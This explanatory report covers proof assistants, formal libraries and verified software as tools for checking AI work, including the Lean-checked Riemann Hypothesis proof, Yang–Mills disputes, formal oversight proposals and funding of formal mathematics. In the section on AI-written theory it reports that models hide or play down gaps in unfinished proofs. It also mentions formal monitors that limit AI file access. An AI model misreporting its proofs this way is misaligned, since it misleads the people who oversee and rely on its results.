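# Funding proof checkers, formal libraries and verified software as a way to make AI safer

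## What is verification infrastructure, and how does it make a task checkable?

Verification infrastructure is the software and formal mathematics that let a computer check whether a proof is valid, or whether a program does what its designers required. Logicians and computer scientists have been building it since the late 1960s, mainly for mathematics, microchips and a small amount of critical software. More recently, people and organizations worried about AI have begun to back it, including ARIA, a British government research agency. Their basic idea is that if a machine can check an AI's work, people can use the work without having to trust the AI.

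The central tool is the proof assistant, a program that checks statements and proofs written in a formal language by a person or an AI. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are well-known examples. ACM SIGPLAN, an association of programming-language researchers, called Lean the de facto choice for AI-based mathematical reasoning when it gave Lean a software award in 2025, according to a June 2026 talk by Lean's developers.

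A proof assistant is a large program, and large programs have bugs, so its designers make one small part, the kernel, responsible for deciding whether a proof is valid. The rest of the software may help a user construct a proof, but if faulty automation produces an invalid one, the kernel will reject it, as *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains. Kernels vary a lot in size. HOL Light, an older proof assistant, has one of several hundred lines of code, according to *A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods* (2019), while van Doorn (2025) tentatively guessed that Lean's has about 20,000. A kernel's own correctness is also hard to prove. *What does it take to certify a conversion checker?* (2025) notes that HOL Light has a certified kernel, but that 30 years of effort had not produced an equivalent for the richer kind of logic that Lean and Rocq use.

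A kernel needs a statement to check a proof against. For software, that statement is the specification, a formal description of what the program must do. Lean's developers give the example of zlib, a compression library that an AI converted into Lean. The AI then proved that, for any input up to a size limit and at any compression level, decompressing the compressed data gives back the original. The four-line theorem doesn't show that the program makes data smaller, because it would also hold for a program that left its input unchanged.

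A formal library is a shared collection of machine-checked definitions and theorems that people use to write specifications and build new proofs. Lean's main library is mathlib. A proof about a program's source code does not automatically cover the machine code that a compiler makes from it. A verified toolchain closes that gap with compilers, operating systems and other supporting software that have their own machine-checked proofs.

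The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a proof to mean what it seems to mean. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who write their own kernels, lists the soundness of the logic, the kernel's code, and the hardware and operating system among the things a Lean theorem depends on. Running a compiled program requires trusting Lean's compiler and a C compiler as well. The trusted base also includes the specification and the axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Lean has three standard axioms, and the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* tells users to print the axioms behind any theorem they mean to rely on. This exposes unfinished proofs, because a user can fill a gap with the word `sorry`, which Lean records as an extra axiom from which anything follows.

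### One small proof

Take the claim that 8051 is not a prime number, or in other words that it is the product of two whole numbers greater than 1. In Lean:

```
theorem splits : ∃ a b : Nat, 1 < a ∧ 1 < b ∧ a * b = 8051 :=
  ⟨83, 97, by decide, by decide, by decide⟩
```

The statement, between the first colon and the `:=`, means "there exist natural numbers a and b, both greater than 1, whose product is 8051". The proof after it consists of two numbers followed by three calls to `decide`. A tactic is a small program that constructs part of a proof, and `decide` is a tactic for claims that a finite calculation can settle.

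The kernel never sees that text. Lean first parses it, expands the abbreviations and then "elaborates" it, which means translating it into a much simpler core language, as Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes. What reaches the kernel is roughly this:

```
name:   splits
type:   ∃ a b : Nat, 1 < a ∧ 1 < b ∧ a * b = 8051
value:  Exists.intro 83 (Exists.intro 97 (And.intro p (And.intro q r)))
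```

Here `p`, `q` and `r` stand for the terms that `decide` built to prove 1 < 83, 1 < 97 and 83 × 97 = 8051.

In Lean's logic a statement is a type, and a proof of it is a value of that type. Checking a proof is therefore the same operation as checking that a value in a program has its declared type. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the steps. For `splits`, the kernel first confirms that no earlier declaration has that name and that the declared type is well-formed, with no undefined variables. Then it works out the type of the value, starting with the innermost parts. It multiplies 83 by 97 and confirms that `r` proves what it should. `And.intro` combines proofs of two statements into a proof that both hold. `Exists.intro` takes a number and a proof that it has some property, and yields a proof that such a number exists. Finally, the kernel compares the derived type with the declared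 one. If they match, `splits` becomes a theorem that later proofs can cite.

If 97 were changed to 95, the tactic would normally fail and report an error. If a buggy or malicious tactic submitted a term anyway, the kernel would compute that 83 × 95 is 7885, not 8051, and reject the declaration. It also rejects a theorem that cites itself as proof, and a second definition under a name already in use. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public website that runs many Lean checkers on the same valid and invalid proofs, includes tests of this sort. One checker, kiota, rejects each in about half a millisecond, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"*.

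The kernel does not check whether a statement is worth proving. Without the conditions `1 < a` and `1 < b`, 1 × 8051 would be a valid proof, but the theorem would no longer be about primes. Faulty definitions carry the same risk. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* considers a proof assistant whose definition of integer multiplication does not represent integer multiplication. The kernel would apply that definition like any other.

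### Finding a proof and checking one

Anyone can find the factors of 8,051, which are 83 and 97, with a few minutes of trial division. No published method would find the two factors of a suitably chosen 600-digit number in a human lifetime, yet an ordinary computer can check them almost instantly by multiplying them. The pair of factors is a simple certificate, an object that is hard to find but easy to check and whose validity implies the property in question. Formal proofs extend the idea to any statement that the formal language can express.

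Finding a proof can be arbitrarily hard. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. A computer could generate every possible text in order of length and run a checker on each. This would eventually find a proof if one exists, but no computable formula gives an upper limit on the search time for every provable statement. If no proof exists, the search never ends. Checking a written proof, by contrast, only requires applying fixed rules to each declaration in a finite text.

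The search for a proof can therefore use any method, including automation that its users do not understand. *Type Checking in Lean 4* cites the computer scientist Adam Chlipala's point that one can believe a proof despite bugs in the search by relying on the kernel that checks the result. The kernel checks proof terms from a language model just as it checks those from any other untrusted source.

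Checking does cost something, and the Lean Kernel Arena measures how much. Its largest valid test is the whole of mathlib, which Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* puts at 5.9 GB and 112 million lines in the format that checkers read. In the round under way in late November 2026, 25 of the 36 entries got through it. A selection:

| Checker | Written in | CPU time for mathlib | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
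| nano-lean | Rust | 63 seconds | 5.0 GB |
| gruszka | Rust | 77 seconds | 2.7 GB |
| kefir | Rust | 5.7 minutes | 2.5 GB |
| nanoda | Rust | 16.0 minutes | 5.9 GB |
| Lean's official kernel | C++ | 33.7 minutes | 9.9 GB |
| lean4lean | Lean | 40.3 minutes | 9.9 GB |
| tenet-hs | Haskell | 53.5 minutes | 11.5 GB |

The arena calculates these times from instruction counts, at a fixed rate of 6 billion instructions a second, to remove differences in hardware. The times are comparable only within a round. Lean's developers count more than 270,000 formalised theorems, so even the official kernel averages under 8 milliseconds per theorem. People spent years writing those theorems. Chris Bailey, who wrote the outside checker nanoda, said on Lean's forum that it can beat the official kernel mostly because it has simpler data structures and memory management, which are possible because it only checks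 proofs (Bailey and Breitner, 2026).

Some proofs take much longer to check than average, because even a short proof can require the kernel to do a long calculation. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026) settles a question about whole numbers up to a hundred trillion by splitting the range across 3,524 certificates. Checking them all exceeds the free allowance of the services programmers use to re-run checks after every change, so the project re-checks its general lemmas each time and relies on stored records for the rest.

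Another way is to let compiled code do the calculation and have Lean accept the answer. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026), which concerns the smallest number of multiplications needed to multiply two 3-by-3 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2, does this in its main proof. This adds Lean's compiler, a C compiler and an arithmetic library to the software that must be trusted. The researchers showed that this can fail by using a toy checker and an out-of-date compiled library to get Lean to accept a proof of a false statement. They also give a second proof that relies on the kernel alone.

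### Solvers and model checkers

Automatic solvers work without a written proof. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver takes a formula about numbers, bit strings or arrays and searches for values that make it true. To show that a program never divides by zero, an engineer has the solver search for an input that makes the divisor zero and confirm that none exists. Z3, a solver that Leonardo de Moura created before he started Lean, caught thousands of defects at Microsoft, but Lean's developers say that Z3's proofs were too brittle for whole programs because minor edits to the code could break them. If a solver reports only that no such input exists, the entire solver also becomes part of the trusted base. To avoid this, the solver can emit a certificate that a simpler program can check. *count-catcher* (2026) applies this approach to solvers that count how many assignments satisfy a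 formula, and turns each valid certificate into a Lean theorem. Its checker has a soundness proof but runs as compiled code, so its developers also tested it on more than twelve million generated and deliberately altered certificates. The checker accepted only those with a correct count.

Model checking suits systems with a limited number of states, such as a communication protocol or a traffic light controller. The tool explores every reachable state. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes the usual setup in formal verification, where a tool takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and reports whether the property holds. If it doesn't, the tool typically provides an error trace, a run of the system that violates the property, which an engineer can replay. Chip designers use model checking routinely. Its main weakness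 is that it scales poorly, because each extra bit of memory doubles the number of possible states. A proof assistant can cover infinitely many cases with a single theorem, but someone has to find the proof.

### Widening the space of checkable tasks

Widening the range of checkable tasks means restating questions that only an expert could judge so that a machine can check the answers. A task becomes checkable when someone supplies a language to state it in, a library of the concepts it uses, and a checker. The theorem about 8051 had all three. Without a definition of multiplication, Lean could not have interpreted the statement, and the kernel would have had nothing to check, however capable the AI trying to prove it.

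*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) ran into a gap of this kind. The project builds a chain of checks from a specification down to a circuit, and no human reviews any of its proofs. Lean's kernel checks the step from the specification to the generated design files. The hardware tools read Verilog, a standard language for describing circuits, and in August 2026 no public tool could translate Verilog in general into Lean. Without a Lean definition of the circuit that a Verilog file describes, the kernel could not check whether the file matched the design. The project used an automatic solver for that step instead, so the result depends on software outside the kernel. The project also wrote a translator for the narrow form of Verilog that its own tools produce. A general translator would let anyone who designs circuits in Verilog pose the same question in Lean.

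Someone could pay for a Verilog translator, but other missing definitions are harder to obtain with money. Seshia and colleagues ask how to specify the part of a self-driving car that tells humans from other objects. Lean can express theorems about such a program, but nobody knows how to write "human" as a condition on the pixels of a camera image. They suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead. For example, a requirement that the car keep a minimum distance from every object while moving does not need a definition of a human.

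## Why would people worried about AI pay for it?

People who back these tools to make AI safer have four uses in mind. They want to rely on an AI's work after reading only a short statement of what it does, and to protect important software from attackers who use AI. Some would let an AI act only when a proof shows that the risk of harm is below a set limit. Others want AI to develop the theory of how to make AI safe, with a proof assistant catching its mistakes. A proof checker could work well for one of these uses and be useless for another, because each depends on different assumptions.

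### Reading the statement instead of the proof

Language models write faster than anyone can read, so people who check their output line by line will fall behind. Miranda (2026) argues in *Asking the Right Question* that people don't have to check mathematics this way. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to hundreds of pages, but the theorem is short. If someone writes both in Lean, the kernel checks the proof, and a person only has to check that the Lean statement means what mathematicians mean by the theorem.

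This works only if the kernel rejects false proofs and the reader understands the statement and the definitions behind it, which must be short enough to read. The statement must also cover everything the reader cares about. Miranda thinks a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof.

This approach got an unusually hard test on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that describes how often prime numbers occur, is that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is ½. Alpöge posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no conventional paper. He said a printed proof would be far too long for any human to check, according to Hindustan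 Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

The statement being proved takes up only two of the 175,187 files, according to pengowray's online map of the code, *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. One of the theorems in those two files is mathlib's own version of the hypothesis. Mathematicians had added that version to mathlib before the AI proof existed (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*), so neither Alpöge nor Claude wrote the statement that everyone else had to trust.

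Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to the tests that AI-written Lean code needs. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* lists his four questions: whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean.

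Andrew Sutherland of MIT had answered most of this by the evening of the announcement. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that every file compiled and that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The copy of mathlib matched the official one byte for byte, which rules out a doctored definition of the zeta function. Lean's official kernel accepted every file. The outside checker nanoda accepted the complete proof in just under 28 minutes, and a newer checker, con-leche, also accepted it. Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, a programming tool from Anthropic, so it matters that others repeated them. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo did so and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

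On 21 November the Lean and mathlib communities certified "both the statement and the proof". Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their announcement, which was endorsed by the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), the non-profit that develops Lean. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that two further checks with the official kernel were still running the next day.

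These checks establish that the Riemann Hypothesis, as mathlib states it, follows from Lean's axioms. The result could still be wrong if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs, or if the proof were valid but mathlib's statement of the hypothesis were faulty. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* goes slightly too far by allowing only for the first possibility. Both are unlikely, since Con-leche comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept an incorrect proof, and people had written and published the statement well beforehand.

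The certificate covers the classical hypothesis, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its $1* (2026). Alpöge's claim is broader, because his code also proves a generalised version about a larger family of functions. Sutherland's checks include the generalised theorem, but its statement is in Alpöge's own files, so a reader has more to inspect.

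The checks didn't explain the proof either. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understands it yet. Alpöge admits that he doesn't follow all of it. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution, but before awarding it the institute normally waits at least two years after publication and looks for general acceptance among mathematicians. In early December it had not decided whether to award the prize.

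The result is still impressive for people who want to oversee AI, because nobody had to trust Claude or read its proof. But mathematicians had agreed on the question for more than 160 years, and it had already been written in Lean. Someone who asks an AI to design a hospital's computer network has no agreed formal statement of what the network must do.

### When experts disagree about the statement

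OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory shows how much harder this gets without an agreed statement. Physicists use the theory to describe three of the four known forces. The Clay Institute offers another million dollars for proving that the theory "exists", meaning it is mathematically sound, and has a "mass gap", meaning it predicts no massless particles. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of existence, but not of the mass gap.

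At first, outsiders could not check OpenAI's 1,147-page proof. OpenAI had given it to five physicists led by David Gross, who wanted to be convinced that it was correct before releasing it. Peter Woit's *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) reports that mathematicians whom OpenAI had asked for advice on releasing results called for immediate publication. On 10 November the physicists said they were satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they had checked that the Lean code corresponded to the problem, but said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. They released the written proof later that month, after more criticism.

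Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, disputes that OpenAI solved the existence half of the problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026) he quotes the official problem description, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, which excludes "weak existence" unless the proof also establishes properties of the theory. Woit says OpenAI has only a weak-existence proof, which shows that a series of approximations has some limit but establishes little about what that limit is like. But Jaffe sat on the committee that judged the existence part proved, and Witten called the result a "very important milestone".

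The dispute is about whether the statement that OpenAI proved answers the prize question, which Lean cannot settle. Lean code can also fail to match the paper published with it. Anders Hansen's team found such a mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

The secrecy also matters for safety, because outsiders have to trust a company that keeps its formal proof private, and the checker was meant to make that trust unnecessary. Within hours of the committee publishing the Lean code, other groups began using AI agents to turn it into readable explanations.

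### From theorems to programs

Max von Hippel, co-founder of an autoformalisation startup, wants to do for software what Lean did for the Riemann proof. He calls this agenda "scalable formal oversight" in *Proofs, Not Prayers*. If a user asked an AI for a calculator app, for example, the AI would have to supply the app and a proof that it has no vulnerabilities or unintended behaviour. A proof assistant would check that proof before anyone ran the app.

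He prefers this to an international pause on AI or training models to refuse harmful requests. He argues that a pause would not stop people from misusing models they can already download, and would give governments a reason to keep training in secret. Training models to refuse fails because whether a request is harmful can depend on who is making it. A bank's own engineer may have a legitimate reason to break into its computers, and a thief can claim to be that engineer.

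Von Hippel acknowledges the limits of his proposal. It only covers things that people can prove or disprove, so it would not stop a model from teaching someone to make a chemical weapon. It costs more than having no safety system, and somebody has to persuade companies and users to pay. It also would not stop a company from using a perfectly secure program to do something profitable but bad for society.

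He faults a pause for failing to control models that people can run on their own computers, but formal oversight has the same limitation, which weakens his case against a pause. A criminal with such a model could simply not ask for a proof. Formal oversight helps people who want to use an AI's code safely, but it doesn't restrain anyone who wants to use an AI to do harm.

### Protecting the targets

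Verified software could protect people from criminals who use AI to find security flaws. Ordinary testing covers only some of the inputs a program might receive, so an attacker looks for a harmful one that the testers missed. AI makes that search easier. A proof can cover every input, so if it rules out a type of attack, even a more capable attacker won't find an input that makes that attack work.

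Companies already use some of this work. In July 2026 Lean FRO noted that Microsoft Research had described using Lean to verify cryptographic algorithms in SymCrypt, Microsoft's encryption library. The same month Amazon's automated reasoning group announced the largest donation in Lean FRO's history.

This is the only one of the four uses that doesn't require whoever runs the dangerous AI to cooperate. But the specification has to rule out the attacks that matter, and the proof has to cover the parts of the system that attackers would otherwise use. A proof that an encryption routine is correct does not help if an employee gives away the password, or if an unverified program on the same machine leaks the key. People also have to install the verified version before the attack, and most of the world's software has no such version.

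### Proving a limit on harm

The most ambitious use, which its supporters call guaranteed safe AI, would check an AI's actions before it takes them. For each action, the AI would have to supply a proof that the probability of harm stays below an agreed limit.

Such a proof needs a world model, a formal description of how the AI's surroundings behave. For example, a proof that a self-driving car will keep its distance would rely on a model of the brakes, the road and the other drivers. If the model left out ice, the kernel would still accept the proof, and the car could still crash. Someone must also define harm precisely enough to calculate its probability, and the AI must find its proofs quickly enough to be useful. Finally, the AI must be unable to take any action that hasn't passed the check.

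Von Hippel mentions a more modest version, in which a formal monitor enforces rules about what an AI may access. Engineers could try to prove that an AI can never open certain files. That claim is about software, so proving it doesn't require a model of roads or people. It also guarantees much less, because an AI could still do damage with the files it's allowed to use.

### Checking AI-written theory

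The remaining hope is that AI will help solve the alignment problem, which is how to build AI systems that do what people intend. *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, written soon after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, urges researchers to demand formal proofs for AI-written results in this field. It reports that models tend to hide or play down gaps in proofs they can't finish, and predicts that this will get harder to detect as they improve. It gives researchers two or three months to write the necessary definitions in Lean and prepare lists of 100 to 1,000 questions each.

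The author, an undergraduate, then tried to start, and found that nobody had formalised most of the relevant concepts, including computational complexity and Nash equilibria (outcomes of a game where no player can gain by changing strategy alone). A project to define them soon became too big for one person.

Besides definitions, a useful theorem would need assumptions that hold for real AI systems. Suppose an AI proves that a training method always produces honest models if the training data covers every situation the models will encounter. A proof checker could accept the proof, but nobody has such data.

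A broader argument from May 2026 rests on a prediction that AI will be close to superhuman at mathematics by early 2027, and that its mathematical ability will improve faster than its ability to do AI research. If so, there will be a period when people can verify and understand AI systems faster than AI can improve them. To use that period, researchers would need better ways to write specifications, tools for getting useful proofs out of models, and organizations that could turn more than $100 million of computing power into results relevant to safety. Ordinary methods may be enough if alignment turns out to be easy, but guarantees become more valuable if it is hard, and AI will have made them cheaper to produce.

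Critics asked why better theory would help safety more than it helps AI companies build stronger models. One answer is that theory has contributed little to the last twenty years of progress in deep learning. Developers can rely on trial and error, whereas a safety measure may have to work every time, including the first. But theory may still improve AI later, and one critic suggested that a full understanding of how neural networks learn could lead to better training methods.

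A more basic objection is that hardly anyone knows which theorems to ask for. On this view, turning a scientific or philosophical problem into a precise mathematical one is usually most of the work, and there are almost no precise problems today whose solutions would help much with AI risk. An AI could be excellent at proving theorems and still be poor at inventing the concepts that alignment needs. Defenders of the argument accept much of this, but reply that if proofs were easy to get, researchers could quickly test a definition's consequences and discard bad definitions. They add that some problems, such as breaking a neural network down into understandable parts, are closer to a precise form than others. This seems right, but the benefit would still depend on people having good candidate definitions to test.

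The Riemann proof supports the prediction about mathematics, although Alpöge chose the approach and guided the early work. It is less reassuring about the gap between mathematics and AI research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, thinks the proof's methods should generalise to anything that can be tested, including "make AI better at making AI" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). If he is right, verification might run ahead of AI development only very briefly, or not at all. *Understanding AI* raises the opposite possibility, that the skill doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding.

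## What has the money for formal mathematics built?

Mathematicians could check the Riemann proof within a day partly because mathlib already contained the statement. Volunteers built most of that library, but since 2025 donors and investors have put more than $300 million into formal mathematics and into AI that writes it. The results so far include better tools, paid reviewers and an enormous amount of AI-written Lean containing definitions that few people have read.

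### Who paid, and for what

The main philanthropic programme is the AI for Math Fund, run by the non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy with the trading firm XTX Markets as founding donor. Grants range from $100,000 to $1 million, and winners must make their code, data and results freely available, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund*. XTX's founder, Alex Gerko, gave another $10 million, split equally between the developers of Lean and those of its library, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*.

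Investors have put in much more. Carina Hong founded Axiom Math, which trains AI models to write Lean, in March 2025. The company raised $64 million in its first round, according to Sacra's *Axiom Math*. Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, reports a second round of $200 million and a valuation of $1.6 billion.

| Date | Source of the money | Recipient | Sum | Purpose |
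|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | XTX Markets and Renaissance Philanthropy | AI for Math Fund | $18 million | A first round, with 29 winning projects |
| 2025 | Alex Gerko | Lean FRO | $5 million | Making Lean usable with more ordinary language |
| 2025 | Alex Gerko | mathlib | $5 million | Wider coverage and paid reviewers |
| October 2025 | Investors led by B Capital | Axiom | $64 million | Building an "AI mathematician" |
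| March 2026 | XTX Markets and Renaissance Philanthropy | AI for Math Fund | $13.5 million | A second round ($10.5 million), small grants and field-building ($3 million) |
| March 2026 | Investors led by Menlo Ventures | Axiom | $200 million | Expanding the company |

Axiom alone has raised more than six times what Gerko and the fund have committed. Public institutions are also involved. In 2025 the American defence research agency DARPA launched expMath, a programme to develop AI co-authors for mathematicians. In October 2026 eight Chinese institutions formed an alliance that aims to bring together more than 1,000 scientists to work on mathematical AI, including formalisation, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*.

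The AI for Math Fund exists to speed up mathematical discovery, and Renaissance Philanthropy does not list safer AI among its aims. Axiom comes closer to what people worried about AI want, because it aims to give AI agents a verified foundation for writing software. Any safety benefit from these investments would mostly be a side effect.

### What the grants paid for

One of the 29 projects connects mathlib to the L-Functions and Modular Forms Database (LMFDB), an online encyclopedia of number theory. Andrew Sutherland, who later checked the Riemann files, leads the project with David Roe of MIT and Chris Birkbeck of the University of East Anglia. The database contains more than a billion specific statements, while mathlib had about 100,000 results when the project won its grant, according to MIT News' *MIT affiliates win AI for Math grants to accelerate mathematical discovery*.

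Modern proofs often depend on facts of this kind. In his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Andrew Wiles needed to know that a certain curve has only finitely many points with rational coordinates, and that none of them corresponds to the type of object he was studying. Computer algebra software can confirm this easily. Proving it by hand is unrealistic, and formalising it may not be easy either.

The team planned to write a formal definition for each type of data in the LMFDB, so that each entry becomes a precise claim in Lean. Users could then search the database from inside mathlib and use its entries as assertions not yet proved in Lean. Roe argues that this is useful because someone looking for a proof considers far more facts than the finished proof needs. A person or an AI could try out thousands of entries and formalise only the few that turn out to matter.

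Until someone supplies those last proofs, the theorem is only as reliable as the database. But the definitions alone would make a large part of number theory checkable in principle. These were still plans in September 2025, when the team was recruiting.

Another grant went to EPFL, a Swiss university, for open-source tools that formalise whole documents. The tools work from a blueprint, which breaks a piece of mathematics into definitions and lemmas and shows how they depend on each other. Gerko's money has paid for more routine work. Renaissance Philanthropy used his gift to mathlib to set up the Mathlib Initiative, which hires professional reviewers. Lean FRO has built Verso, which turns a single source file into both a PDF and an interactive web page, and is testing a version of Lean that runs without installation. Most of its roadmap for September 2026 to February 2027 is about turning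 these prototypes into reliable tools.

### How a library grows

The first large projects in Lean showed how much missing definitions can hold mathematicians back. In 2019 Kevin Buzzard and two colleagues set out to define perfectoid spaces in Lean. Peter Scholze had won a Fields Medal for inventing these objects. The team had to combine more than 3,000 other definitions, according to Hartnett in *The Effort to Build the Mathematical Library of the Future*. They succeeded, but could do little with the result because Lean lacked most of the mathematics that uses it. Patrick Massot, one of the three, called it "a bit ridiculous" that Lean had perfectoid spaces but not complex analysis.

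Scholze then challenged Lean users to check a theorem that he himself wasn't sure of. Buzzard recalled on Lean's forum that fewer than ten lines of the paper reduced the theorem to a statement about undergraduate-level objects. The volunteers formalised the proof of that statement, which was about eight pages long, in six months. The reduction took them over a year because it used concepts that mathlib didn't have.

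The next project that needs those concepts can import them, so work on a library makes later projects easier. Mehta quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that "the more formalized proofs you have, the more formalized proofs you can make".

Work in a formal library compounds only if the parts fit together. If two contributors define the same object differently, a theorem about one version doesn't automatically apply to the other until someone proves that the definitions agree. Mathlib's reviewers therefore look for duplicated work and ask contributors to prove results in the most general useful form. Rothgang's *Growing mathlib* reports that by 2025 the library had 230,000 theorems and 116,000 definitions from 650 contributors, but only 26 maintainers who could accept new material.

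A library also needs upkeep. Early versions of Lean often broke definitions and theorems written for the previous version, and volunteers constantly had to repair them, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). The source text can also change. Johan de Jong, who started the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry, announced in *Update* (2026) that he had gone through all the readers' comments and published a new version. A formal copy of such a text has to be updated for changes in both Lean and the text.

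### What AI has done to the price

Until recently, even easy material was slow to formalise. According to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, Floris van Doorn of the University of Bonn said that a one-page textbook proof takes days or weeks when all the concepts are already in the library. *Theory-Level Autoformalization* lists five years for formalising the four colour theorem and eleven for Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack spheres.

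In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Buzzard had been leading a project to do the same by hand and expected it to take several more years. Dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved about 30,300 intermediate theorems, 29,500 of which are used in the final version. *Claude формализовал доказательство Великой теоремы Ферма за 11 дней* (2026) puts the output at about 6 billion tokens (the word fragments a language model produces), or roughly 200,000 for each theorem in the final version.

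Smaller projects no longer need a company's resources. TNW's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that three researchers with personal Claude subscriptions took three days to formalise Vinogradov's theorem, which says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. In 2025, Buzzard thought that formalising global class field theory, a large part of twentieth-century number theory, was a "fantasy". He says, in a passage quoted by the link blog skybrian-links, that a mathematician announced a formalisation of it on Lean's forum in June 2026.

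These figures leave out some of the cost. Claude's proof of Fermat's theorem rests on mathlib, which took hundreds of people years to write. Compiling the proof also takes a powerful computer. Buzzard wrote on his blog, Xena, that his own computer quickly ran out of memory when he tried, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The code is also organised differently from mathlib. Ullrich (2026), one of Lean's developers, counted 60,475 files in the Fermat proof and 8,312 in mathlib. The median file in the proof has 63 lines, compared with 186 in mathlib. But the proof's 13 million lines average about 215 per file, so a minority of very long files must contain most of the code.

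### The Stacks Project in Lean

On 4 November 2026 Axiom released a Lean version of the entire Stacks Project. De Jong began the original in 2005, and hundreds of mathematicians have contributed to it. The Stacks Project was an obvious target because it lays out the foundations of algebraic geometry, which studies the shapes that equations describe and supplies tools to much of number theory. Ashvin Swaminathan of Axiom told Mehta that the subject had been a "huge black hole" in formal mathematics. Anyone who wanted to check a new paper in the field first had to formalise decades of background.

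The text suits machines unusually well because every result has a permanent four-character tag and a proof that cites the tags it relies on. Axiom's agents could therefore see which results depended on which, and many agents could work at once. The company gave them a loose hierarchy and let them find their own tasks. They turned 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean, more than six times the size of mathlib.

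That is roughly 2,100 lines of Lean a page, or about fifty for each printed line if a page has forty lines. For Fermat's theorem, the same calculation gives 100,000 lines for each page of Wiles's paper, but Wiles relied on a large literature that Claude also had to formalise. The Stacks Project proves most of what it uses, so its ratio is a better guide to how much Lean an AI writes for a page of advanced mathematics.

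Some of that length is unavoidable because Lean needs steps that a human author leaves out, but some is probably waste. In *sloplib* (Buzzard, 2026), a forum discussion about whether AI should write a library of its own, Buzzard guessed that AI proofs would be ten times as long as an expert's. Joseph Myers suspected that an AI might also use ten times as many intermediate results as it needs and repeat whole topics in slightly different versions. If each of these three problems made the code ten times longer, it would be a thousand times too long. There is no human-written formalization of the whole Stacks Project to compare against, so nobody can say how much of the 16 million lines an expert would have cut.

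Long proofs are still valid, but they take more time and memory to check and are harder to repair when Lean or mathlib changes. Matthew Ballard added in the same discussion that "giant slop proofs" make AI work less well, because a model has to fit the relevant code into its limited working memory.

### Can anyone build on it?

Axiom Math's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* calls the library "the largest integrated, reusable library of formalized mathematics ever built". The company's instructions for contributors, however, divide it into StacksCore, which people have checked against the original text and brought up to mathlib's standards, and StacksFrontier, which AI agents wrote and nobody has yet reviewed in that way. Lean has checked the proofs in both. Axiom Math names four maintainers who review every change, and invites outsiders to help move code from StacksFrontier to StacksCore.

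Four people can't do this alone, since reading all 16 million lines would take them about 16 years at 1,000 lines each per working day. Checking only the definitions and statements would be much quicker, but it wouldn't bring the proofs up to mathlib's standards. AI could do much of the tidying, and Axiom hopes eventually to move as much of the code as is reasonable into mathlib. Until then, the code is reusable mostly in the sense that other people's code can import it.

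Experience with earlier AI-written code is discouraging. In February 2026 Math, Inc., an AI company, used AI to formalise results on sphere packing that a group of mathematicians was already working on. The group tried to clean up the company's code for the eight-dimensional case, but found it wasn't worth the effort and threw the code away. They then did the work properly, still with a lot of help from AI. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) tell this story as a warning in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*. All seven are prominent in the Lean and mathlib community, though they stress that they speak only for themselves.

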